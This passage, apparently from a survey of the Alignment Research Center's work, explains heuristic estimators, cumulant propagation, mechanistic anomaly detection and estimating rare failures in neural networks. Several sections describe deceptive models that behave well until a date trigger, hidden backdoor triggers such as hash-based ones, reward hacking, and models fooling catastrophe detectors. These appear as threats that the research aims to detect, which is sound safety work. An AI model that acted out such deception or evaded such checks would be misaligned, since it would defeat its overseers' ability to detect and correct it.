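That is harmless unless someone chooses the arguments to reach a particular estimate. Such a person can push the estimate of some infinite sums as far as they like in either direction by revealing only the terms that suit them. A debate between two such people doesn't fix this, because one side's terms may be larger and so move the estimate further per argument. Christiano and colleagues thought the problem was confined to badly behaved quantities, and wrote that otherwise it would cast doubt on the whole project. This matters for AI because a program would have to search for the explanations,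 and the search might favour reassuring ones.

Logical induction, described above, also assigns probabilities to unproved statements, but it weights methods by how well they have predicted. A logical inductor might eventually come to rely on arguments like the one about twin primes, but the first such argument it encountered would not by itself change its probabilities. ARC wants to know what makes such an argument good before it has any track record.

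### Mean, covariance and cumulant propagation

A small circuit of logic gates shows how an argument can correct an estimate. Let a, b and c be independent bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. One gate computes X = a AND b, another computes Y = a AND c, and a third outputs X AND Y. We want the average output, which is the average of the product XY because AND is the same as multiplication for values of 0 and 1.

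Mean propagation goes through the circuit gate by gate and records only the average of each value. X and Y both average 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the estimate for the output is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The true value is 1/8, because the output is 1 exactly when a, b and c are all 1. The estimate is too low because X and Y share the input a.

Covariance measures how far the average of a product differs from what independence would give:

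E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

Covariance propagation records these terms as well as the averages. For the covariance between a product PQ and a third value R, it uses the rule

Cov(PQ, R) = Cov(P, R)E[Q] + E[P]Cov(Q, R),

which ignores any relationship that involves all three values at once. A fair bit has a covariance of 1/4 with itself, so two applications of the rule give

Cov(X, a) = 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/8,

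Cov(X, Y) = 1/8 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/16.

The corrected estimate is 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8, which is correct. We reached it from the circuit's wiring, without running the circuit on any input.

In this setting, an argument is a list of the pairs whose covariance the program should compute. The program treats every other covariance as zero. An empty list gives 1/16, while a list with the pairs (a, a), (X, a) and (X, Y) gives 1/8. In a circuit with n gates, tracking all the pairs takes time proportional to n², so a short list of the important pairs can save a lot of computation.

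Covariances are not always enough. If we add a third gate, Z = b AND c, the probability that X, Y and Z are all 1 is still 1/8. Mean propagation gives 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64. Each pair has a covariance of 1/16, and including these terms raises the estimate to 1/64 + 3 × (1/16 × 1/4) = 1/16. The missing 1/16 comes from a dependence among all three values that pairwise covariances don't include.

Statisticians call such a term a joint cumulant. The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the covariance, and each higher one is the part of an average product that smaller groups of variables don't account for. Cumulant propagation tracks some of these higher cumulants and sets the rest to zero, which extends the presumption of independence to larger groups. Christiano and colleagues reported that tracking higher cumulants kept improving their estimates but took more computation, though they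 didn't publish the experiments. ARC later developed the method for much larger calculations, including neural networks, as the next section describes.

The method does have a serious flaw. Suppose X, Y and Z now stand for any three quantities with mean 0 and variance 1, that Cov(X, Y) = Cov(Y, Z) = 0.9, and that the program isn't tracking Cov(X, Z). If it fills the gap with zero, then

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 0 = −1.2.

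A square can't have a negative average. This example has a good fix. If X and Z are related only through Y, their covariance should be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the estimate becomes 0.42. But the same problem can occur with higher cumulants, and Christiano and colleagues knew of no fix for those that avoids an exponential slowdown. Replacing every negative answer with zero would discard what the program had computed and break linearity. Cumulant propagation therefore has every property on their list except respect for proofs.

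### Surprise accounting

An estimator can use an explanation that someone supplies, but a program that searches for explanations also needs a way to score them. Suppose a circuit with eight inputs outputs 1 for all 256 input combinations. Checking every combination is a valid proof of this, but each of the 256 results still looks like a coincidence, so the proof doesn't reduce the number of coincidences left to explain.

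Christiano and colleagues suggested adding up two kinds of surprise, in an idea that ARC later called surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains once we have it.

An event with probability 2^(−k) has k bits of surprise. If each output of the circuit were a coin toss, 256 outputs of 1 would have 256 bits of surprise, and explaining them by checking every case saves no bits. Suppose instead that the last gate is an OR gate whose inputs are a value and its negation. Describing this arrangement takes only a few bits and removes all the surprise that the output is always 1, so it scores much better as an explanation.

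But the number of bits needed to describe the arrangement depends on which alternatives were possible. If each gate could have been either AND or OR, it takes one bit to specify that a gate is OR, and with more kinds of gate to choose from, it takes more. The choice of alternatives is arbitrary, and for a trained network it is even less clear what they should be. The 2022 paper used the length of the argument as a stand-in for its surprise and described this as too crude. In *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, the Alignment Research Center still described surprise accounting as informal, with many missing details.

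### Errors that should be unpredictable

If you expect to raise an estimate tomorrow, you should raise it today. Probability theory has an exact version of this rule, called the law of iterated expectations, and the 2024 paper looked for a counterpart that would narrow down what a good G looks like. The proposed property, iterated estimation, concerns a set of arguments Π and a smaller set Π′ taken from it:

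G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

In the square-root example, the estimate after the first proof is 90.5. If G then estimates what its answer will be after the second proof, it should also return 90.5.

Christiano and colleagues also wanted a stronger property called error orthogonality. It requires that

G( (Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0

whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are subsets of Π. In words, G's estimate of one quantity should be no help in predicting its error about another. If it did help, we could improve the estimate of Y by adding some multiple of the estimate of X, so G can't have made full use of its arguments.

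Both properties are appealing but hard to use. A program could satisfy iterated estimation trivially by recognising any expression of the form G(Y | Π) and returning G(Y | Π′). Even the simplest equation that follows from either property contains the code of G, which is what the researchers are trying to find.

They therefore tried a version without self-reference. Instead of asking what G believes about its own errors, it asks whether the errors average out over a known distribution of problems. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

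E[(Y − f(Y)) × X] = 0,

where the average runs over the problems Y. When X is always 1, this only requires the errors to average zero. Other predictors test for subtler biases.

One of the two test cases was the permanent of a square table of numbers. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The number of products grows so fast that large permanents are infeasible to compute exactly, but the presumption of independence gives several quick estimates. For the small table, the estimate is 10.5 using only the row totals, 12 using only the column totals, and 12.5 using only the grand total.

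How should G combine them? Linear regression finds a weighted sum that is accurate with respect to all three. However, it gives a negative answer for some tables with no negative entries, such as a three-by-three table of zeros with a single 1, and these tables can't have a negative permanent. A more natural combination for such tables starts with the grand-total estimate and corrects it once for rows and once for columns, which amounts to

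row estimate × column estimate ÷ grand-total estimate.

For the small table this gives 10.5 × 12 ÷ 12.5 = 10.08, very close to the true value of 10. But the formula is not accurate in the defined sense, because it multiplies corrections and the definition is based on adding them.

In the other case, the average product of correlated normal variables, finding the exact weights for a linear combination of estimates is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle. Computing approximate weights is feasible unless some of the estimates nearly duplicate each other. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the approach based on accuracy was unlikely to succeed, but left open whether any other formal version of the principle would work.

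The negative permanents resemble the negative squares in cumulant propagation. In both cases, a method adds up partial information in a sensible way but gets an answer that a one-line proof rules out. Linearity and respect for proofs may be hard to reconcile in an efficient program, although neither paper shows that it's impossible. After two years of work, ARC understood the difficulty better but still had no satisfactory general estimator.

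### Mechanistic anomaly detection

ARC wanted heuristic arguments for mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), its plan for the vault. MAD checks whether the usual reason for expecting to see a diamond still applies.

The small circuit gives a rough picture. Let a be 1 when the diamond is in the vault, and let b and c be 1 when two cameras are working, so that X = a AND b and Y = a AND c are the cameras' "diamond" signals. The signals agree more often than chance would suggest because both depend on a, and their covariance of 1/16 reflects this. Now give the circuit one more input, t, which stands for tampering and sets both signals to 1 regardless of everything else. In all the training cases t is 0. The check then has three steps:

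1. Find an explanation of the agreement in the training cases. Here it is that both signals depend on a.
2. When both signals report a diamond in a new case, work out how likely this was according to that explanation alone.
3. If it was very unlikely, flag the case.

Suppose a robber takes the diamond and tampers with the cameras, so that a = 0 and t = 1. Both signals still indicate a diamond, but they would both be 0 if they depended only on a, so the check flags the case even if the owners don't know what t does.

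This would solve ELK for the purpose that matters most to the owners. They could gather cases where they are confident that the diamond is safe, explain why the predictor expects to see the diamond, and reject every plan that the check flags. This scheme has no reporter answering questions, so it doesn't matter that training can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. For this, Christiano and colleagues needed an estimator that deduces a network's behaviour from its structure instead of from samples.

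The toy version leaves out most of the difficulty. Its wires have labels, but nobody knows in advance which of a real predictor's activations correspond to *a*. The explanation must also be neither too general nor too specific. "Something sets both signals to 1" explains the training cases, but it also covers tampering. An explanation that relies on the vault being well lit would raise a false alarm every night. To use MAD, ARC would need a principled way to decide which changes of mechanism count as anomalies.

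In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) made an early, optimistic prediction of significant progress within six months on two of the three parts of its plan: a formal definition of explanation, and a test of whether a new case fits one. In its later overview, ARC still considered mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) its most promising way to tell mechanisms apart. By then it had also proved some results about backdoors, hidden triggers that someone plants in a network, and it treated defences against them as an analogy for MAD.

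The mixed results with "quirky" language models, described above, are useful evidence about whether changes of mechanism leave detectable traces in current networks. But they barely test ARC's proposal, because a detector can check whether an explanation applies only if someone has first defined what an explanation is.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (ARC, 2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer says he thinks that MAD, if it worked, would solve both deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well in training but pursues other aims later, and reward hacking, where it earns a high score in a way nobody intended. But he writes that nobody has turned this hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone given serious evidence for it. He adds, "I can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work", and doubts that anyone else at ARC can either.

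Winer speaks only for himself, and he says that many of his colleagues remain optimistic. Still, his admission is striking because it came more than three years after the prediction of progress within six months. ARC's version of MAD has reached only the first degree on the scale above, because it is a problem about trained networks that no theorem or algorithm yet solves. Winer's outline of ARC's plan for aligning a powerful AI now lists MAD as optional. ARC has mostly set MAD aside while it works on understanding why models perform well.

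## Estimating a network's behaviour without sampling it: the principle and the results so far

By 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) could list the properties that a good heuristic estimator should have, but it had no way to judge whether a partial success was good enough. That year it settled on a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* explains. ARC now wants to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as one could by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

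Random sampling is a hard benchmark to beat because it works for any network and its errors shrink predictably as the number of samples grows. But it estimates rare events poorly, and these include some of the failures that worry alignment researchers most.

### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose a developer has a catastrophe detector, a program that reads a model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The detector may take much longer to run than the model, so she can't check every output after release and uses it in training instead. One algorithm looks for kinds of input on which the detector's average score is high, and another adjusts the model's weights to lower that average.

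A model smarter than the detector could fool it, a problem ARC hoped to solve with mechanistic anomaly detection. But even with a perfect detector, someone has to measure the average rate of catastrophe. If the model causes a catastrophe on one input in a trillion, a sample of a billion random inputs will almost certainly contain none, so the measured rate will be zero and training won't correct the behaviour.

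ARC researcher Jacob Hilton argues that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of failure matters, because a change in the inputs can make a rare failure common. His example (Hilton 2025, *Low probability estimation*) is a model that always checks whether the year is 2032 yet, behaves well until then, and afterwards does something completely different. Testers could change the dates in the documents they feed it, but a capable model might detect that other details don't fit. They could also randomise every detail they are unsure of, such as the president's name, so that a tiny fraction of the documents would be convincing. An algorithm that can estimate tiny probabilities might then reveal the danger, even if nobody has found a document that triggers it.

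ARC uses a simple case to illustrate how knowing a network's structure could help. Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three conditions all hold. Each holds on one input in a million, and the structure of the model shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Finding this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating the three conditions separately would take about a million runs each, or 3 million in total.

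This shortcut works only if the three conditions are actually independent. If a hidden trigger set off all three together, the probability of a catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The estimator therefore needs an explanation of the network that would reveal such a trigger.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC states its goal as a conjecture, the matching sampling principle (MSP). It concerns a network M with weights θ that takes a context c and a random input x and outputs a number. For a developer concerned about catastrophes, M includes the detector. An estimator G estimates M's average output over all x for a given c. G receives the weights, the context, a tolerance ε and an explanation π, which is a formal description of the network's structure.

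The principle says that for every architecture there is an estimator G, and for every choice of weights θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε > 0:

1. G runs in time O(Time(M) / ε²), meaning at most a constant multiple of the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. G's squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no worse than that of sampling:

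   E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

3. G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error of sampling. If we average N independent runs, that error is the variance of a single run divided by N, or ε² times the variance when N = 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, G gets roughly the time of 10,000 runs and has to be as accurate as their average.

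ARC includes the context because otherwise π could simply contain the network's average output, and G could copy it. With long enough contexts, there are too many possible questions for a short explanation to list all the answers, so it has to contain information that helps with questions in general. ARC only asks for accuracy on average over the contexts, because a context might encode a computer program for the network to run, and an explanation written before the program is chosen can't help with every program.

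The reason to expect such an estimator to exist is ARC's intuition that when the obvious estimate is wrong, the error comes from either structure or chance. Suppose mean propagation estimates that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but it really does so about 49% of the time. Around 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. It might arise because some gates share inputs, as in the small circuit of the previous section. The explanation can then include this, and G can correct its estimate without running the circuit. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. The explanation then only has to identify those bits, and G can check all 1,024 combinations.

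The circuit with 10 relevant bits also shows why ARC doesn't always expect to beat sampling by much. If G only has time to check 512 of the combinations, it has to guess one half for each of the rest. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of sampling's, a modest improvement. ARC hopes for much larger gains on trained networks, because training gives them a lot of structure that an explanation could describe.

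An explanation is useless if nobody can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle in which one algorithm trains the network and another builds the explanation. The training algorithm T turns a string of random bits s, which determines things like the starting weights and the choice of training examples, into the trained weights θ = T(s). The claim is that for every T there is an explaining algorithm E, at most a constant factor slower, that turns the same bits into an explanation π = E(s). G then has to match sampling on average over s as well as c. If E takes as long as T, the developer pays twice as much for training, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe. It is harder to tell whether networks have explanations that can be found this quickly, and most of ARC's results so far concern cases that need no explanation.

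### What "mechanistic" excludes

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the MSP is not yet a precise conjecture. In his overview of ARC's research, Winer gives the working rule that you should never assume behaviour you haven't seen looks like behaviour you have seen. He illustrates it by asking for the average of the Liouville function λ(i) over the whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰, about a billion. λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) = −1.

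Suppose we check 100 of these numbers and get +1 for 60 of them and −1 for 40, so that the values add up to 20. A sampler divides by 100 and answers 0.2. Winer's mechanistic estimator instead assumes at the start that λ is +1 about half the time, and that its value for one number tells us nothing about its value for another. The first estimate is therefore 0, and each check fills in only one of about a billion unknown terms. After 100 checks, the estimate is

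20 / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000002.

Both methods use the same 100 values, and both may choose the numbers at random. They differ only in whether they treat those values as evidence about all the others. Here the mechanistic estimate is much better because the true average is very close to zero. For a function that always returns +1, the mechanistic estimate would be far off. It would still be almost zero after 100 checks and would stay there until someone supplied an argument for why the function never changes.

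ARC accepts this rule because a deceptive model might behave well on every input that testers try. The rule prevents an estimator from taking that as evidence that the model behaves well elsewhere. Winer applies the rule to the parts of a network too: if two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator can't assume that they are correlated in general. By this standard, even ARC's example with the three conditions is only partly mechanistic, because it uses sampling to estimate each condition.

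Without a definition, people can disagree about whether a borderline method counts, although ARC says its opinions on this are strong enough to guide its research. The time and accuracy requirements are much easier to check, because anyone can run an estimator and compare it with sampling.

### Half-spaces and random products

ARC first tested the principle on problems that involve no training. In one of them, the task is to estimate the chance that a random direction x in n-dimensional space is within 90 degrees of each of k given directions, which were also chosen at random. Each of the k directions defines a half-space, and the chance equals the fraction of all directions that lie in every half-space. It is also the chance that a network with a single layer of random weights outputs only zeros.

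The Alignment Research Center (ARC) solved this by taking the directions one at a time. After each one, the algorithm replaces the condition "x has met every requirement so far" with the low-degree polynomial that fits it best. It then calculates the exact average of the final polynomial. With more computing time, it can use polynomials of higher degree. Finding the best fit by ordinary regression takes time proportional to 1/ε⁴, which is too slow to compete with sampling. ARC reduced this to roughly 1/ε² by writing the polynomials in a more convenient form.

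Similar methods can estimate how often a random assignment of "true" and "false" satisfies a random logical formula, and the permanent of a matrix whose entries are randomly 1 or −1. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes all of these as expectations of random products and considers its methods for them relatively general, but the methods rely on the symmetry of completely random problems. When ARC announced the half-space result, it had no general solution for directions that are more likely to point one way than another, or for directions chosen by a learning algorithm.

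### Networks with random weights

ARC's strongest results are for untrained networks, whose weights are still random. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), layered networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. Each network has L hidden layers of n neurons. Its weights are independent normal random numbers with variance 2/n, and its inputs are n independent normal random numbers. The task is to estimate, given a particular network's weights, the average of each output over the random inputs.

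Running such a network takes about n² operations per layer, so for a fixed number of layers, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε².

Wu and colleagues instead use cumulant propagation. The algorithm starts from the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has a variance of 1, and all the other cumulants are zero. From these and the weights, it calculates the cumulants of the sums in the first layer. It then approximates ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero, by a polynomial and calculates the cumulants of the result. It repeats these steps for each layer until it reaches the means of the outputs, without running any inputs through the network.

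The algorithm only tracks cumulants up to some order K, which works because the network is wide. Each neuron adds up many small, nearly independent contributions, so its sum is close to normally distributed, and a normal distribution has no cumulants beyond the second. Covariances between different neurons are also small, around 1/√n, but a neuron's covariance with itself, its variance, doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. If an algorithm approximates these terms as roughly as the others, its error doesn't shrink either. Wu and colleagues therefore take more care with terms in which the same neuron appears more than once, which makes the squared error fall in proportion to 1/nᴷ. They tested the algorithm with and without this correction, and the errors matched the prediction in each case.

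They also proved two theorems about networks with a fixed number of layers, as the width n grows:

- **Theorem 5.1.** A mechanistic algorithm reaches an average squared error of O(ε²) in time O(n²/ε²), the same as sampling up to a constant factor.
- **Theorem 5.2.** If ε² is no larger than about 1/n², a version that stores the cumulants more compactly needs only O(n/ε²), which is faster than sampling by a factor of n.

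The second theorem's condition means that the estimate must be precise enough that sampling would need on the order of n² runs or more. Both theorems also require 1/ε to grow no faster than some power of n. The proofs cover networks with polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs with more work.

The constant factors depend on the number of layers, so the theorems don't establish how wide a network has to be before the algorithm beats sampling. Wu and colleagues compared the two on ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. With 4 hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute. For the same compute, their squared error was typically 10 to 100 times lower, and in some cases more than 100 times. With 2 hidden layers,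 it was around 1,000 times lower. With 8 layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current programs do less well when measured by running time, because operations that make up a small share of the arithmetic take most of the time. Wu and colleagues think better programming could fix this.

They also tried a sampling method that spreads the inputs more evenly than random sampling does. It improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, so the advantage of cumulant propagation isn't only due to comparing it with a weak baseline.

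The rare-event test is closer to what ARC wants the method for. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in each network with a function that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output became the probability of an unusual event. Their algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that, and it beat every other method they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

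This is encouraging, but a large value in a random network is a particularly easy kind of rare event. It occurs when many small contributions happen to point the same way, which is what the cumulants describe. A model that waits until 2032 to behave badly would do so through a specific mechanism learned in training, and the experiment doesn't test whether the algorithm could account for such a mechanism.

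Because the estimates vary smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can use them directly. Wu and colleagues distilled a random "teacher" network of width 16 into a "student" of width 8, training the student to imitate the teacher. They used cumulant propagation to estimate the average difference between the two networks without running them on examples, and adjusted the student to reduce that estimate. This "mechanistic distillation" worked, but was slightly less compute-efficient than ordinary distillation. They suspect this is because their guarantees apply to random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as it learns.

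The idea of training on such estimates is older than the MSP. Wu and colleagues credit Fischer and colleagues with training small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, mostly using only means and covariances. ARC is particularly interested in training against dangerous events that ordinary training may never sample.

The random-network result reaches the second and third degrees on the scale from the first section, with theorems about a simplified form of a network that people use and an algorithm that beats a baseline on an artificial case. The result is limited to random weights and inputs from a known normal distribution. Wu and colleagues don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, or for narrow networks as the required precision keeps increasing.

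### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Because ARC's algorithms were weak on deep networks, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (May 2026) invited outsiders to improve on them, with at least $100,000 in prizes. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of random ReLU networks and estimates the average value of each neuron in the final layer. According to AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, any method is allowed, including sampling. The score depends on the squared error, with a bonus for using less computation than permitted. Entrants may use language models to write their programs.

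Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of their algorithm depends on the ratio of depth to width, and the two phases of the contest differ a lot in this respect. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* gives the sizes:

| | Width | Depth | Depth ÷ width | Permitted operations per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | about 2.2 × 10¹² |

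In both phases, the permitted computation is enough for roughly 65,000 ordinary runs of the network, if we count one multiplication and one addition per weight.

AIcrowd had planned to announce the results on 1 October 2026, but it extended the deadline for entries to 17 October, so there is no official outcome yet. It will decide the final ranking by running each team's chosen program on new networks.

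*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes its author's Phase 1 entry, a program that runs each network on a fixed, carefully arranged set of inputs. Its squared error on the public test networks was about 2.7 times lower than that of the contest's sampling reference, and its score, which includes the bonus for saved computation, was 4.2 times better. The method seems closer to clever sampling than to cumulant propagation, since it infers the average from the outputs on particular inputs. It is hard to tell from the informal definition of "mechanistic" whether the method qualifies.

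Phase 2 may suit ARC's approach better, because its networks are much wider for their depth. *Everything we tried* (504aldo) reports that a one-person team stood around tenth on the provisional leaderboard with a version of cumulant propagation that tracks cumulants up to the third order and used only about a quarter of the permitted computation. These are entrants' reports on provisional tests, so they don't establish which kind of method will win. Even a clear win for cumulant propagation would only show how well it works on networks with random weights.

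### The first steps towards trained weights

In a random network, many small effects mostly cancel out. Training can select weights for which these effects add up, and then the high-order cumulants that the algorithm ignores may be the ones that matter. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part, which training has selected, plus a random remainder, but they leave the details to future work.

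In its first serious attempt to handle trained weights, ARC studies a network with one very wide hidden layer. The weights into that layer are random, and only the weights out of it are trained. ARC wants an estimator that works for every choice of the trained weights.

Ordinary cumulant propagation would probably fail here, so ARC instead approximates the network, up to its last activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs. The cumulants of the polynomial's value are infinite sums of terms built from its coefficients, and one can estimate the average output from these cumulants. Calculating the coefficients would take too long, so the explanation π supplies them. If the hidden layer is very wide, an explanation about as long as the list of its weights can include all the coefficients that matter. ARC believes a second algorithm could learn these coefficients while gradient descent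 trains the network.

This makes it the first of ARC's cases in which an explanation is useful. The remaining difficulty is adding up the infinite sums fast enough. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is time to approximate them by brute force. For hidden layers that are large but not enormous, ARC reported substantial progress in 2025 but no complete solution. ARC also acknowledged that the setting is narrow, and that the finished algorithm is likely to be so complex that it might be slower than sampling in practice.

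### Tiny networks that ARC can't explain

Fully trained networks are hard to estimate without sampling, even when they are tiny. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, each trained on a simple task. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read the numbers one at a time and use the same weights at each step to update a short list of values. ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder to estimate than MLPs, even when their weights are random, because reusing the weights allows more intricate structure to form.

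To ARC, explaining such a network means producing a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs. The smallest network it describes in detail has 10 weights and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to pick the smaller one. It gives each position a score and chooses the higher score. Because the network only multiplies, adds and replaces negative values with zero, the plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges. In each wedge, the difference between the scores has the form

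Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

with positive numbers a₀ and a₁. The network is right when Δ is positive for x₀ > x₁ and negative for x₀ < x₁. In four of the wedges, a₀ and a₁ differ in a direction that can't cause a mistake. In the other two they agree to within about one part in 2,048, so the network errs only when x₀ and x₁ are almost equal. The share of such inputs is about

1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000,

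very close to the error rate that ARC measured. The calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

ARC also applied surprise accounting to this explanation. Checking the signs of the 10 weights and the sizes of four of them adds 14 bits of surprise. Comparing the coefficients in four wedges adds 4 bits, and the two near-equalities add 11 bits each. The total is about 40 bits, which ARC considers plausibly equal to the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, so it regards the network as fully understood.

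Going through the wedges one by one doesn't scale, because their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work for a network with 32 weights that reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. This roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less understands the network.

The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Some of its 16 hidden neurons have recognisable functions. One approximately holds the largest number read before the most recent one, and another holds the amount by which the most recent number raised the maximum. ARC extended this idea to build a network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy. But it could interpret only about five of the trained network's neurons this way, and the rest have much denser connections. ARC also had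 no way to track the errors in its approximate descriptions, so it couldn't use those descriptions to get a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

Running the network on a thousand random sequences gives an estimate of that accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. ARC has posed a public challenge to find a mechanistic method that does as well with the same compute, which it says it would consider a major breakthrough. The challenge was still open in August 2026. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, a post announcing Paul Christiano's return as executive director, ARC wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone and that it couldn't yet do so even for the simplest networks. Later that month, the abstract of Hilton's talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (2026) described matching sampling on these models as surprisingly difficult.

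I think these small networks are stronger evidence about the state of the programme than the theorems on random weights. The 432-weight network is tiny compared with any commercial model, and researchers know exactly what task it performs. If the methods can't yet explain its success, they still handle trained networks much less well than random ones.

### Rare outputs of small language models

ARC has also experimented with small but real language models, without trying to explain them completely. Hilton describes work in which he and Gabriel Wu tried to estimate how often a model would produce a particular unlikely output. Their models were transformers, the usual architecture for language models, with one, two or four layers and roughly a million weights. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, they used cases where the model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word)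 was one specific token, such as "tree".

They chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and gave each method about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. With that much computation, ordinary sampling would usually produce no examples of the chosen token. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model about a billion times.

The best of their methods that use the model's internals works on the activations in the last hidden layer. The researchers run the model on a sample of inputs and split each input's activations into two parts, A and B, chosen to be uncorrelated across the inputs. They then treat A and B as independent and combine every A with every B, so a thousand inputs give a million artificial combinations. A sorting trick lets them count how many combinations would produce the target token without checking each one. The method applies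 the presumption of independence to a trained model, but it isn't mechanistic in ARC's later sense, because it assumes that the A and B parts of new inputs will resemble those already sampled.

They compared it with two versions of importance sampling, which favours inputs more likely to produce the target token and then gives each result less weight to correct for the bias. Importance sampling treats the model largely as a black box, but these versions also used gradients, so Hilton acknowledges the distinction is a little arbitrary.

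The two versions of importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by the method based on splitting the activations. Ordinary sampling and a simpler method that fits a normal distribution did worst. So a method that relies on an independence assumption improved on ordinary sampling in trained language models, but not on importance sampling. That improvement is about as close as ARC has come to the fourth degree of connection.

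This matters for interpreting the MSP, which only requires an estimator to match naive sampling. Wu and colleagues make a stronger conjecture, that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it has access to the way the weights were selected. This would mean, for example, that one could predict how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without playing any games. The language-model experiments don't refute the conjecture, because Hilton and Gabriel Wu used only the last layer and had no explanation of how the models worked. The experiments do show that naive sampling can be easy to beat for rare events.

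Hilton still expects importance sampling to fail in the cases that matter most. It has to find inputs that make the catastrophe more likely, and a model could have a trigger that is easy to recognise but practically impossible to construct. For example, a cryptographic hash function turns an input into a string of digits that is easy to calculate but hard to work backwards from. If a model misbehaved only when the hash of its input began with a long run of zeros, a search for such inputs would fail. Someone examining the model's structure might still find the branch that leads to the bad behaviour.

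The inputs in these experiments were also artificial, since the researchers chose each token independently of the others. Nobody can write down the distribution of questions people ask a chatbot, and one can't deduce from a model's weights how often they ask for homework help. Winer thinks an estimator may learn such things from samples without defeating the purpose of the rule. Gradient descent has heavily optimised the network to look good to its developers, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised the world in that way. The estimator could therefore fit a model of the inputs to real examples and then reason mechanistically about what the network does with those inputs. By mid-2026, according to Winer, ARC had spent very little time on this problem.

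## Infra-Bayesianism: learning when the world is outside the learner's hypotheses

ARC has mostly put off the question of how an estimator should model the inputs it gets from the world. Vanessa Kosoy takes up a more general version of this question near the start of her agenda. Any learner has to act in a world more complicated than the models it can hold, and she wants to know what guarantees are possible for such a learner. She developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel to try to answer this.

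### What the learning-theoretic agenda is for

Kosoy first set out her learning-theoretic agenda in 2018. Its goal is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, meaning systems that build detailed models of the world and use them to plan towards goals. She concentrates on agents because she fears catastrophes from systems that plan well towards bad goals. She also expects that protecting people from those systems will take another capable planner with good goals.

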